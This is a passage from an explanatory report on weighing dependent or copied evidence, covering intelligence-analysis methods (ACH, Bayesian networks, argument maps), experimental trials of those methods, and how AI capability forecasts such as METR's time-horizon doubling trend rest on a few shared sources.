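Refugee reports of missiles were harder to handle. Before 1962, more than 200 agent and refugee reports had alleged missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Rating their reliability would have meant assuming the answer to the question under study, but ignoring them would have meant giving a hundred reports no more weight than one. Zlotnick suggests asking how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were on their way than if they were not. The analyst then doesn't have to judge each refugee's credibility, but still has to estimate how many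 such reports would circulate if no missiles were coming.

Intelligence collection on Cuba was massive but covered few subjects, so grouping the reports left the analysts with few units of evidence. The final odds therefore depended heavily on the starting odds of ten to one, which were partly intuitive. Zlotnick concludes that perhaps the best an analyst could do would be to report how far the evidence had shifted the odds. That is useful advice whenever many reports turn out to have few origins, because people who disagree about the starting odds may still agree about the shift.

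The CIA also applied the approach to other warning problems. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, compares Bayesian and conventional methods on a question that arose in August 1969, whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear capabilities within a month. In the Middle East reports of the mid-1970s, a coordinator gathered items from several analysts and circulated one list. Schweitzer writes that the analysts submitted surprisingly few of the same items. The items may still have been dependent, since two differently worded statements from Cairo could reflect one decision. Each analyst had to judge the overlap alone, and the coordinator imposed no common grouping.

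### Multiplying conditional likelihoods

Instead of merging dependent items, an analyst can give each one only the weight it adds to those before it. Heuer himself suggests that analysts may replace the marks in the matrix with numbers, by asking how probable each item would be if the hypothesis were true. If the items are dependent, each probability must also take the earlier items into account. For three items the rule is:

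**P(E1, E2, E3 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H) × P(E3 | E1, E2, H)**

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". David Schum, who spent much of his career studying evidence in law and intelligence, used likelihood ratios in this way to work out the force of different combinations of evidence. Dependence can make items redundant, but it can also make them synergistic, so that they are stronger evidence together than they would be separately.

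Suppose the newspaper would have printed the guard's story whatever caused the explosion, but that the allied service questioned the guard again before reporting. He is somewhat more likely to repeat his story if it is true. The analyst might enter these figures:

| Evidence | Probability if sabotage | Probability if accident | Likelihood ratio for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's statement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
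| Newspaper report, given the statement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Allied report, given the statement and newspaper report | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| No trace of explosives | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rising pressure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the last two items are independent of the others and of each other, the joint ratio is 2.25. Starting from even odds, the probability of sabotage is then 69%. It would be 60% if the allied report were a pure copy. If the analyst instead gave each of the three reports a ratio of 6, it would be 98%.

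Even with pure copies, these figures favour sabotage, while the merged matrix favoured an accident. Merging corrects the double counting, but the merged matrix still gives the guard's statement no more weight than either of two much weaker items. An analyst who uses inconsistency scores may therefore still reach the wrong verdict.

The analyst needs one probability for each item under each hypothesis, just as with independent evidence. Each judgment is harder, though, because the analyst has to keep all the earlier items in mind. The analyst can check the judgments by repeating the analysis with the items in reverse order. The order should not affect the final answer, so if the result changes, the judgments are inconsistent.

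Analysts have reason to write the calculation down instead of doing it intuitively. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* tested whether people judge the same evidence consistently when they assess it in several equivalent ways. People who had to combine a lot of evidence in their heads sometimes counted redundant testimony twice or treated contradictory testimony as corroboration.

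### Bayesian networks

*Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models* (Ben-Bassat, 2013), a paper written in the 1980s, describes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Each node represents a question with several possible answers, and each link has a table showing how probable an answer to one question is given an answer to another. When the analyst enters an observation, a computer updates the probabilities throughout the network.

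For the explosion, the analyst would draw an arrow from its cause to the presence or absence of strangers beside the tank, and another from there to the guard's statement. Arrows would also run from the statement to the newspaper report and from that report to the allied report. Once the statement is in the network, the two copies add no further evidence. If the allied service had found a second witness, the analyst would draw an arrow directly from the strangers' presence or absence to the allied report, which would count as separate evidence that they were there. If the guard admitted that he had made up his story, the analyst could enter the admission once and the computer would remove the effect of his statement and its copies.

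The analyst also has to decide which way the arrows in a network run. Zlotnick gives the example of President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962, which Kennedy hoped would deter the Soviet Union from putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who applied Bayes' rule mechanically might reason that Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if missiles were coming, and so raise the probability of missiles without considering the warnings' possible deterrent effect. A network can include an arrow from the warnings to the Soviet decision, whereas in an ACH matrix the warnings would be one more row of evidence.

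A network can also represent two causes that may both be real. In Ben-Bassat's example, either a burglary or an earthquake may set off an alarm. News of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. But both could happen on the same day, and an analyst using ACH would need a separate column for that combination.

These advantages depend on getting the network right. If an item depends on three yes-or-no questions, its table needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and for most political events nobody has the data to estimate them. A missing arrow is an assumption of independence that is easy to overlook. Ben-Bassat notes that some contributors, such as military officers, may report their conclusions without the evidence behind them. If two officers relied on the same source, the network will count that source twice unless the analyst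 finds out.

Users also need training. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes a US research programme that tested several group-analysis systems on volunteers. One of them, BARD, used Bayesian networks, so its users first had to learn Bayesian reasoning and how to build a network. Teaching volunteers enough in a couple of hours was a significant challenge. Professional analysts could spend longer on training, but they would also face less tidy problems.

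### Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram that links evidence to a conclusion through intermediate claims. Boicu and colleagues based their system, Co-Arg, on Schum's work. In their example, an analyst asks whether a sect called Hakka has chemical weapons, and breaks the question down into whether it has the expertise, the materials and the money. A source with a good record says that one member has a chemistry degree. The analyst thinks the report is very likely true, but only likely that a member with such a degree would give the sect the necessary expertise. The system takes the lower of the two ratings, so on this evidence alone, Hakka likely has the expertise.

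An analyst can see from a map like this when two branches end in the same report, if each branch goes back to the original observation. The analyst still has to judge separately what the second report should add. *Evaluating corroborative evidence* considers two witnesses who independently testify to the same claim. If the second witness supports the claim directly and also makes the first more believable, the same testimony may be counted twice. The map's author has to choose which link to draw, or explain why both are justified.

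Co-Arg's rules for combining ratings take the lower value when every part of an argument is necessary and the higher value when any one part is sufficient. If an analyst applied the higher-value rule to two reports that each made a claim very likely, the claim would remain very likely. The rule would keep a copied report from raising the rating, but it would do the same to a report from a second, independent witness.

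*Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (Robinson, 2021) uses argument maps that show which arguments attack which others. An argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it or if other accepted arguments defeat its attackers. The analyst tests how much an argument matters by removing it and checking whether the conclusion changes. This is close to Heuer's Step 6, but the analyst can also remove a whole set of arguments at once. In the explosion example, that set would be everything that rests on the guard's word.

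Robinson also describes a version with probabilities. To simplify the calculation, he assumes that whether one argument holds is independent of whether any other does, though he points to ways of relaxing this assumption. An analyst who keeps the assumption and enters the guard's statement and its two copies as separate arguments will count the same story three times, as in the original matrix.

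## What do experiments show about these methods?

Experiments give little reason to think that ACH makes judgments more accurate. Only one of the ACH trials described here included correlated evidence, and its ACH users tended to count the same information twice. People who use no technique often make this mistake too, but many can correct it once something draws their attention to the overlap. Bayesian networks have done better in tests, though the main test compared teams that used them with individuals who did not.

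### A trial with 50 intelligence analysts

The CIA's 2009 training manual calls ACH highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the technique on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took ACH training before the experiment and used all eight steps of the technique during it. The other half worked however they liked and took the training afterwards.

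The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a person came from. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also knew how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which six of those traits the person had. If the traits are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The two groups compared with these answers as follows:

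| Measure | No technique | ACH | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities | 154% | 177% | 100% |
| Average error in each probability | 21 points | 26 points | 0 |
| Agreement with the correct ranking of the tribes (correlation) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Agreement with the true usefulness of each trait (correlation) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 1 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Judgments are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Both groups' totals were far above 100%, and the ACH group's total was higher. ACH users also made larger errors, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.43. Effect size is the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At this effect size, an analyst picked at random from the ACH group had a 62% chance of being less accurate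 than one picked from the other group.

With so few analysts, this result could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so the trial does not establish that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely. Both groups also did badly, given that random numbers would have had an average error of 33 points. The analysts' probabilities carried so little information about the order of the tribes that any difference between the groups was hard to detect.

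ACH helped analysts see which traits were useful, and the effect was very large (*d* = 1.59). Yet the final probabilities of ACH users who were better at this were hardly more accurate, whereas analysts in the other group who were better at it did give more accurate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this result and wanted others to repeat it. They suggest that working along the rows helps analysts judge each item, but that adding up inconsistencies is a poor way to combine what they have learned.

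In a 2019 article on the same trial, Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the analysts' written work. According to a later summary in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), 80% of the analysts without ACH training drew up a matrix like ACH's anyway, and most of those with the training ignored the advice to count only inconsistencies. The trial therefore compared two groups who worked in fairly similar ways, which may explain why their results were close. However, ACH users were less likely to take account of the tribes' shares of the population, which are the starting probabilities and have no place in the ACH matrix.

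The trial cannot show how well either group handled dependent evidence, because its correct answers assume independence. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not require this assumption, but they saw no sign that analysts had thought about dependence. Dependence could have changed the answers a great deal. In every tribe, the share of people who speak the Zimban language equals the share who have a political affiliation. The person to be classified spoke Zimban but had no affiliation, so if the traits are independent, they cancel out exactly. But if the Zimban speakers in one tribe are mostly the same people as its political members, this combination would be rare there and would count against that tribe. An analyst who allowed for this would have been scored as less accurate.

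### Evidence with grades instead of numbers

The ACH trial used exact percentages, which analysts rarely receive. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence closer to the kind that analysts see. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check, in which one answer was described as "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with Admiralty grades.

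These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers compared each participant's judgments with the probabilities that participant had earlier attached to each phrase and grade. For example, someone might take "likely" to mean 75%, trust an A1 informant 95% of the time and trust an F3 informant 55% of the time. If the background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist, the F3 informant agrees and the A1 informant says gang member, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance that the suspect is a gang member.

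ACH users and people without a technique both favoured the hypothesis that Bayes' rule implied from their own judgements about 65% of the time (*d* = 0.06). ACH users were slightly less consistent between cases that were identical except for swapped labels. Their probabilities differed by 22 points, against 18 points in the other group (*d* = 0.20), though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. A claim with a 50% chance of being right should have had no effect on the ACH scores, but it had about a third as much effect as a certain one.

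The scoring scale may be one source of the inconsistency, as an argument by Mandel and colleagues suggests. ACH doesn't specify how strongly an item must conflict with a hypothesis to be marked −2 instead of −1. Suppose five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. An analyst who marks the mild conflicts −1 and the stronger ones −2 gets −5 for A and −6 for B, and so prefers A. If the same analyst reserves −2 for still stronger conflicts, B scores −3 and becomes the preferred hypothesis.

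Everyone in the graffiti experiment changed their minds too little. On average, the Bayesian probabilities were 33 points away from 50%, while the participants' probabilities, corrected so that each pair added up to 100%, were only 13 points away (*d* = 1.54). This mistake can partly cancel out double counting. A person who gives each report too little weight but counts it three times may end up near the right answer, and may become less accurate if they learn only to merge the copies.

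The participants also seem to have misread an Admiralty grade. On average, they gave an F3 claim a 44% chance of being accurate, although F means only that nobody can judge the source's reliability. If there are only two possible answers, a report from a source that is right 44% of the time is evidence for the other answer. Karvetski and Mandel cite unpublished research in which 82 intelligence experts put the same grade at 53%, so experts may interpret it better.

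### Changing the layout of the matrix

Dhami and colleagues tested whether the layout of an ACH matrix reduces confirmation bias, which was one of Heuer's main aims. They gave 161 students and staff at a British university a problem with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Participants would choose hypothesis A if they counted only the supporting evidence, and B if they counted both kinds or only the inconsistencies.

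Among people who saw an ACH matrix with the hypotheses across the top, 62% chose A, similar to the 67% among those who read the same information as text. When the researchers gave each hypothesis its own row instead, the figure fell to 39%. The association between layout and choice was modest (φ = 0.24, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect). The researchers' explanation is that people find it easier to read all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next. This layout would also place copied reports side by side, but the experiment did not include any, so it is unclear whether people would notice the copies or count each one as separate evidence.

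Their other experiment casts doubt on whether analysts need this remedy. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets using an ACH-style matrix, 66% weighed both supporting and inconsistent evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on inconsistent evidence. Nearly all of those who weighed both changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on inconsistent evidence, as ACH recommends, did the same, though that group had just nine people.

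### Trials on bias and in legal cases

Whitesmith tested ACH in 2019 with an intelligence scenario. Karvetski and Mandel report that it did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Half learned ACH, and the rest received only some information about cognitive bias. According to Dhami and colleagues, both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and their ratings of his guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the students who learned ACH reported using the matrix.

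In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested whether ACH could stop expert witnesses from favouring the side that hired them. The 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. Each read an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. Half of them then used ACH.

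Participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim. ACH was supposed to narrow this gap, but on a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.23 with ACH and 0.14 without it. This difference was not statistically significant. ACH accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in credibility ratings and about 1% of the variation in the choice of evidence. The trial had fewer than its planned 206 participants, so it could have missed a small effect.

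Some older results are more favourable. In a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias among non-analysts but not among analysts. The experiment had only 24 participants in four groups, so neither finding is secure.

The people in these trials who did not use ACH usually still worked with some structure. Most of the British analysts drew a matrix without being told to, the law students had just read about cognitive bias, and German courts already require expert witnesses to consider other explanations and try to rule them out. The results therefore suggest that educated people who already compare rival hypotheses gain little from the remaining steps of ACH. They are only weak evidence against comparing hypotheses in the first place.

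### The ACH trial with correlated evidence

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule, using a task that included correlated evidence. Neither method improved accuracy or dealt effectively with the correlation. Karvetski and Mandel report that two of the items were perfectly correlated, so anyone who knew one learned nothing from the other, but ACH users tended to rate both as if they were independent. This tendency became stronger when the researchers made the redundancy easier to see.

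Karvetski and Mandel think that ACH encourages users to copy the marks from an earlier row when a new row resembles it. This is a reasonable way to follow the instructions, because two identical items, taken separately, do have the same relation to each hypothesis. The mistake comes when the user adds up the column, and nothing in the matrix shows that the rows overlap.

The failure of the Bayesian method suggests that replacing marks with numbers is not enough if analysts still judge each item on its own. A different trial would be needed to establish how well they can judge each item in light of the ones before it.

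The other trials dealt with dependence in these ways:

| Trial | Treatment of dependence |
|---|---|
| Mandel and colleagues | Scored the answers as if all traits were independent |
| Karvetski and Mandel | Told participants to assume that the evidence was independent |
| Dhami and colleagues | Varied the layout and the credibility of the evidence, but not its dependence |
| Whitesmith | Measured confirmation bias and the effect of order |
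| Maegherman and colleagues | Measured the choice of questions and the ratings of evidence and guilt |
| Otzipka and Volbert | Measured credibility ratings and the choice of evidence |

The case that ACH mishandles correlated evidence therefore depends on one experiment with mock analysts and the argument from the design of the matrix. Repeating the experiment with professional analysts would be more useful than running another trial with independent evidence.

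### Do people notice a shared source?

Across four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), participants were equally confident in a true consensus, where the agreeing reports each rest on a different original source, and a false consensus, where they all rest on the same one.

People may still be able to tell a true consensus from a false one. In 2022, Desai and colleagues found more evidence that people distinguished the two when the experimenters made it clear that the original sources in a true consensus were independent. Some participants in the earlier work may have doubted this, in which case it was reasonable for them not to give the true consensus much extra weight.

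People can also recognise that sources are dependent without allowing for it. In experiments with a medical case and a criminal one, participants correctly identified the dependent sources when asked, but did not give independent evidence more weight than dependent evidence when they revised their beliefs. Those who saw a strong dependence did treat the evidence as more redundant. An analyst's note that two reports share a source may therefore achieve little unless a later step in the analysis uses it.

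Enke and Zimmermann's participants double counted the signal from one computer, so the researchers ran further versions of the experiment to find out why. When they increased the number of messages but kept the arithmetic the same, people neglected the correlation more. This supports their view that the main difficulty is noticing the overlap and thinking it through, not calculating. People with stronger cognitive skills did better, but those who took longer to answer did little or no better. In the researchers' experimental market, overlapping news distorted prices, so competition between traders did not remove the mistake.

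Participants who had worked with both overlapping and independent signals succeeded, whereas in the ACH trial a more obvious overlap made matters worse. These results are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that people who estimate a number can correct for the overlap they notice by working back to the original signals, while people filling in a matrix have nowhere to record it. If so, a procedure that draws attention to shared sources would also need a step in which the analyst changes the weight of the evidence.

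People sometimes handle correlation without following any procedure. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* reports that people who judged pairs of correlated observations in a visual task weighed them roughly as theory requires. But they could learn from many similar observations during the task, while an analyst who receives three reports about a factory doesn't get that practice.

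### When dependent reports are worth more

Merging or discounting dependent reports is sometimes wrong. The psychologist Toby Pilditch and colleagues argued in 2020 that dependent reports can sometimes be more informative than independent ones, for instance when they contradict each other.

Suppose a junior analyst working alone has a 0.8 probability of reporting that a laboratory is making a weapon if it is, and a 0.2 probability if it is not. (These figures are invented.) Her report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose she first reads a senior colleague's report that there is no weapon. She is reluctant to contradict him, so she reports a weapon only if her own evidence is very strong, which happens with probability 0.4 if there is a weapon and 0.04 if there is not. If she still reports a weapon, her report has a likelihood ratio of 10.

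If the senior analyst's denial has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, two independent reports would cancel out and leave a prior of 20% unchanged. With the dependence, the joint ratio is 2.5 and the probability rises to 38%. The same reluctance makes her agreement weaker evidence. If the senior analyst had reported a weapon, the same behavior would have led her to agree with probability 0.96 when there was one and 0.6 when there was not, a ratio of only 1.6.

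Dependence can also help when part of the evidence is missing. If the junior analyst has combined her senior colleague's evidence with her own, a reader who sees only her report may find it more informative than one from an analyst who worked alone. The advantage disappears if the reader then finds the senior analyst's report and counts it separately. Analysts therefore need to know how one source influenced another, not just that it did. Automatically dropping every dependent report would also discard dissent from people who spoke up despite good reasons to stay silent.

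### Tests of Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent this kind of influence, because its tables can give the probability that the junior analyst reports a weapon after each possible report from her colleague. But people may not be able to build such a network well enough to benefit from it. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes a test of BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi), one of four systems funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In the Delphi method, group members first answer separately, then see one another's answers and revise their own.

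Teams using BARD did better than individuals using ordinary office software on each of three reasoning problems, by more than one standard deviation each time. By contrast, none of the trials above found that ACH made people's final judgments significantly more accurate.

It is not clear how much of the advantage came from the networks. The teams had several people to catch mistakes and pool ideas, so with any reasonable method they might have done better than individuals. The same researchers had earlier found that building networks also helped people who worked alone, which suggests that teamwork was not the whole explanation. Comparing teams with and without networks would give a clearer answer.

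The problems also had answers that the researchers could calculate, so a careful reader could work out from the text how the variables depended on one another. In intelligence work, discovering who copied from whom is often the hardest part. The result is good evidence that networks help people reason about dependencies they know of. It is weaker evidence that networks would have helped the analysts who relied on Curveball, because those analysts would have needed to know which dependencies to draw.

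### Correcting and averaging judgments

Mandel and colleagues found that simple arithmetic improved analysts' judgments more than ACH did. They first corrected each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. For example, judgments of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each falls by 5 points. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected judgments of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging across groups of three gave most of the benefit.

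Part of the fall in error occurred because averaging moves extreme guesses towards the middle. When the researchers averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. But only averaging real analysts' judgments improved the ranking of the four tribes, so those judgments must have contained some knowledge that individual errors had hidden. Karvetski and colleagues also found that correction and averaging greatly improved accuracy.

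Averaging can only remove errors that differ from one analyst to another. If 50 analysts have all counted a copied report twice, their average will contain the same error. There is slight evidence that ACH makes this problem worse. Karvetski and Mandel report that, in the trial with correlated evidence, averaged judgments were more accurate before people used ACH than afterwards, and that the gap widened as the groups grew. We would expect this if ACH had led its users to make the same mistakes, although other explanations are possible.

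### Is accuracy the right test?

Supporters of structured techniques can reply that these trials measure the wrong thing, because a technique could make reasoning visible to colleagues even if it didn't improve the user's accuracy.

In a 2016 pilot review, the research organisation RAND compared finished US intelligence products that used structured techniques with others that did not. Those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications, which helps policymakers who need to know what else might happen. But RAND did not check which judgments proved correct, and nobody had assigned the techniques at random. Analysts who chose to use them may have been more thorough to begin with, or may have had more time.

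Transparency is a reasonable argument for ACH, but supporters have also claimed that the method improves judgments. The CIA's manual, for example, presents it as a way to overcome cognitive biases. Mandel and colleagues also say that two of them repeatedly met intelligence professionals who saw no downside to using the techniques. If ACH makes analysts less consistent or less likely to use starting probabilities, that is a downside to weigh against the clearer record.

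The claim that the transparency of an ACH matrix helps colleagues catch a shared source is plausible, but none of the trials above tested it. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers the same case as a matrix and as an essay, hiding a copied report in both, and counting how many reviewers find it in each.

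## How independent are the sources behind AI forecasts?

They are less independent than the number of publications suggests. In 2026, for example, several organisations stated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every four months, and three of those statements go back to measurements by one nonprofit. Forecasters can trace AI claims to their origins as intelligence analysts do, but they need to look for more than copied stories. Two reports can overlap in five ways:

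| What the reports share | Example | What the second report can still add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two forecasters fit a trend to one table of test results | A check on the arithmetic and the choice of curve |
| Measuring instrument | Two laboratories run the same test on different AI models | Evidence about another model, but not about whether the test is sound |
| AI models tested | Two institutes give different tests to the same models | A check on the first test, but little about future models |
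| An organisation reporting on itself | A developer publishes its own test scores and its own forecasts | More detail, from a source with the same motives |
| Deference among forecasters | A forecaster moves towards a respected colleague's estimate | Whatever the forecaster knew before moving |

The same pair of reports can overlap in several of these ways.

### Who measured the four-month doubling?

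METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives AI models a suite of tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then calculates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of tasks AI can complete, down from seven months in an earlier trend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts this under the heading "Evidence from the outside world". That evidence is almost certainly METR's, because METR found the seven-month trend and estimated 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic credits with 12-hour tasks. Anthropic also cites a Claude model that completed four-minute tasks in March 2024 and another that completed 90-minute tasks a year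 later. The three examples imply a doubling every 3.2 months over two years, or every four months over the second year alone, so the estimate depends a good deal on the starting date.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared its own results with METR's. Help Net Security's news report on that work, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, gives METR's doubling time as 4.2 months since late 2024. This figure is for METR's 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Because the article is about AISI, a reader could easily mistake the figure for AISI's own measurement.

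The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a range of 4 to 4.5 months in its April 2026 timelines update. Its model projects the growth of METR's time horizon, so this is a third estimate based on the same measurements.

Any flaw in METR's work therefore affects all three statements. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so anyone who had fitted a trend to the old figures had to refit it.

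The choice of tasks matters more. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and about 15% of them are public. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Using the lower figure in Anthropic's comparison for the second year raises the doubling time from 4 months to 5.3 months. A trend fitted to many models would change less.

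The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR has timed people on many of the shorter tasks, but it relies on estimates for most of the longer ones. A main author on METR's original paper says this hardly affects the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. But he also reports a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if it has consistently over- or underestimated the long tasks. The newer four-month claim depends on that acceleration, so it is less certain than the older seven-month claim.

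METR corrects for dependence among the tasks in its suite. The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Forecasters who collect statements of the four-month figure need a similar but stricter correction, because statements based on the same measurements are closer to copies than to related tasks.

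### One curve behind three horizons

METR can calculate a horizon for any success rate, and forecasters may be tempted to treat a trend in the 80% horizon as confirmation of a trend in the 50% horizon. The author of the METR post warns that the 20% and 80% horizons are "not fully independent estimates" from the 50% one. METR fits a single curve to each AI model's results, and the curve has only two adjustable numbers:

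**horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)**

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 80% the term in brackets is 1/4, and at 20% it is 4. If we multiply the 80% and 20% horizons, the fours cancel and leave *h* squared, so we can calculate any one of the three horizons from the other two.

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 12 hours for 50% success and 1.2 hours for 80%. These figures imply a 20% horizon of 12² / 1.2, or 120 hours. That is four times the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so METR could not have observed the model at that length and the number comes from extending the curve.

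The shared curve can also lower a model's 80% horizon when the model has got no worse at anything, because improvement on very hard tasks may flatten the curve. When METR compared alternative curves, the version that best predicted results on held-out tasks gave every AI model the same slope. Under that version the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both would double at the same rate and the 80% trend would add no information to the 50% trend.

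### Do separate cyber tests confirm the trend?

AISI uses its own cybersecurity tasks, so its results do not depend on METR's tasks or timings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

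The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a third set of measurements. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals, and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. The statements have these origins:

| Statement | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Whose measurements |
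|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 8-fold | METR's |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 months | 6- to 8-fold | METR's |
| AISI on software tasks | 4.2 months | 7-fold | METR's |
| AISI on cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 6-fold | AISI's |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4-fold | Lyptus Research's |

The five statements therefore come from three sources. The two sources other than METR give somewhat slower growth, though they measure a different skill. They still support the broader claim that progress has sped up, since Lyptus Research's figure for the whole period since 2019 was 9.8 months. AISI's estimate changed from 8 months to 4.7 within one winter, which is a reason not to take differences of a few weeks seriously.

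All three instruments also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI's results, like the other two, come from a time-horizon benchmark. METR calls human completion time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for an AI model. If the proxy misleads in the same way for software and cybersecurity, a third benchmark of this kind will repeat the error, much as more sightings of tanker trucks could not test the assumption about Iraqi chemical weapons.

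The tests also become unreliable at about the same point. They all measure the newest models worst, and those models provide the evidence for the fastest trends. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest tasks, even though AISI limited how much text each could process. AISI's researchers said that without that limit, success rates would be too high to estimate the time horizon reliably. METR had a similar problem in March 2026 with Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was closest to the end of METR's task suite, so its estimate depended most on the choice of curve.

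How much it matters that two studies tested the same models depends on the question. METR and Lyptus Research both tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. This overlap helps a forecaster who wants to know whether those models can do long tasks, because the results of one test can be checked against the other. But suppose the forecaster wants to know whether fast growth will continue until 2028, and a single advance in training produced most of the recent gains. Every competent test would detect those gains, so the forecaster would have several good measurements of one advance but no additional evidence that another will follow.

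### What developers contribute to outside evidence

Anthropic's heading separates METR's evidence from what the company reports about its own research, but outside tests still depend on developers in some ways. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 when the public tasks were excluded. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research problems, on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. METR suspects that the drop merely reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. This seems reasonable, but anyone who prefers the 12-hour figure is relying partly on Anthropic's word.

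In other, less innocent cases, a developer has influenced what a benchmark under another organisation's name measured. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes one involving FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. In another case, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

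Investment is another signal that developers partly control. Large technology companies are spending heavily on AI, and some forecasters read this as a sign that people with money at stake expect rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest investors are often the companies with the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other and do not count as separate confirmation. A company may also invest because it fears a rival will succeed first, regardless of how likely it thinks rapid progress is.

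### RAND's claim that forecasting methods agree

The RAND review mainly examines when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defining AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It says that "multiple independent forecasting approaches" (expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power) "show directional movement toward earlier AGI arrival dates". It adds that the consistent shift across independent methods strengthens the signal, though all the methods have significant limitations.

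This is a claim about direction. The dates themselves are far apart:

| Method | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2060 (survey of 2022) | 2047 (survey of 2023) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
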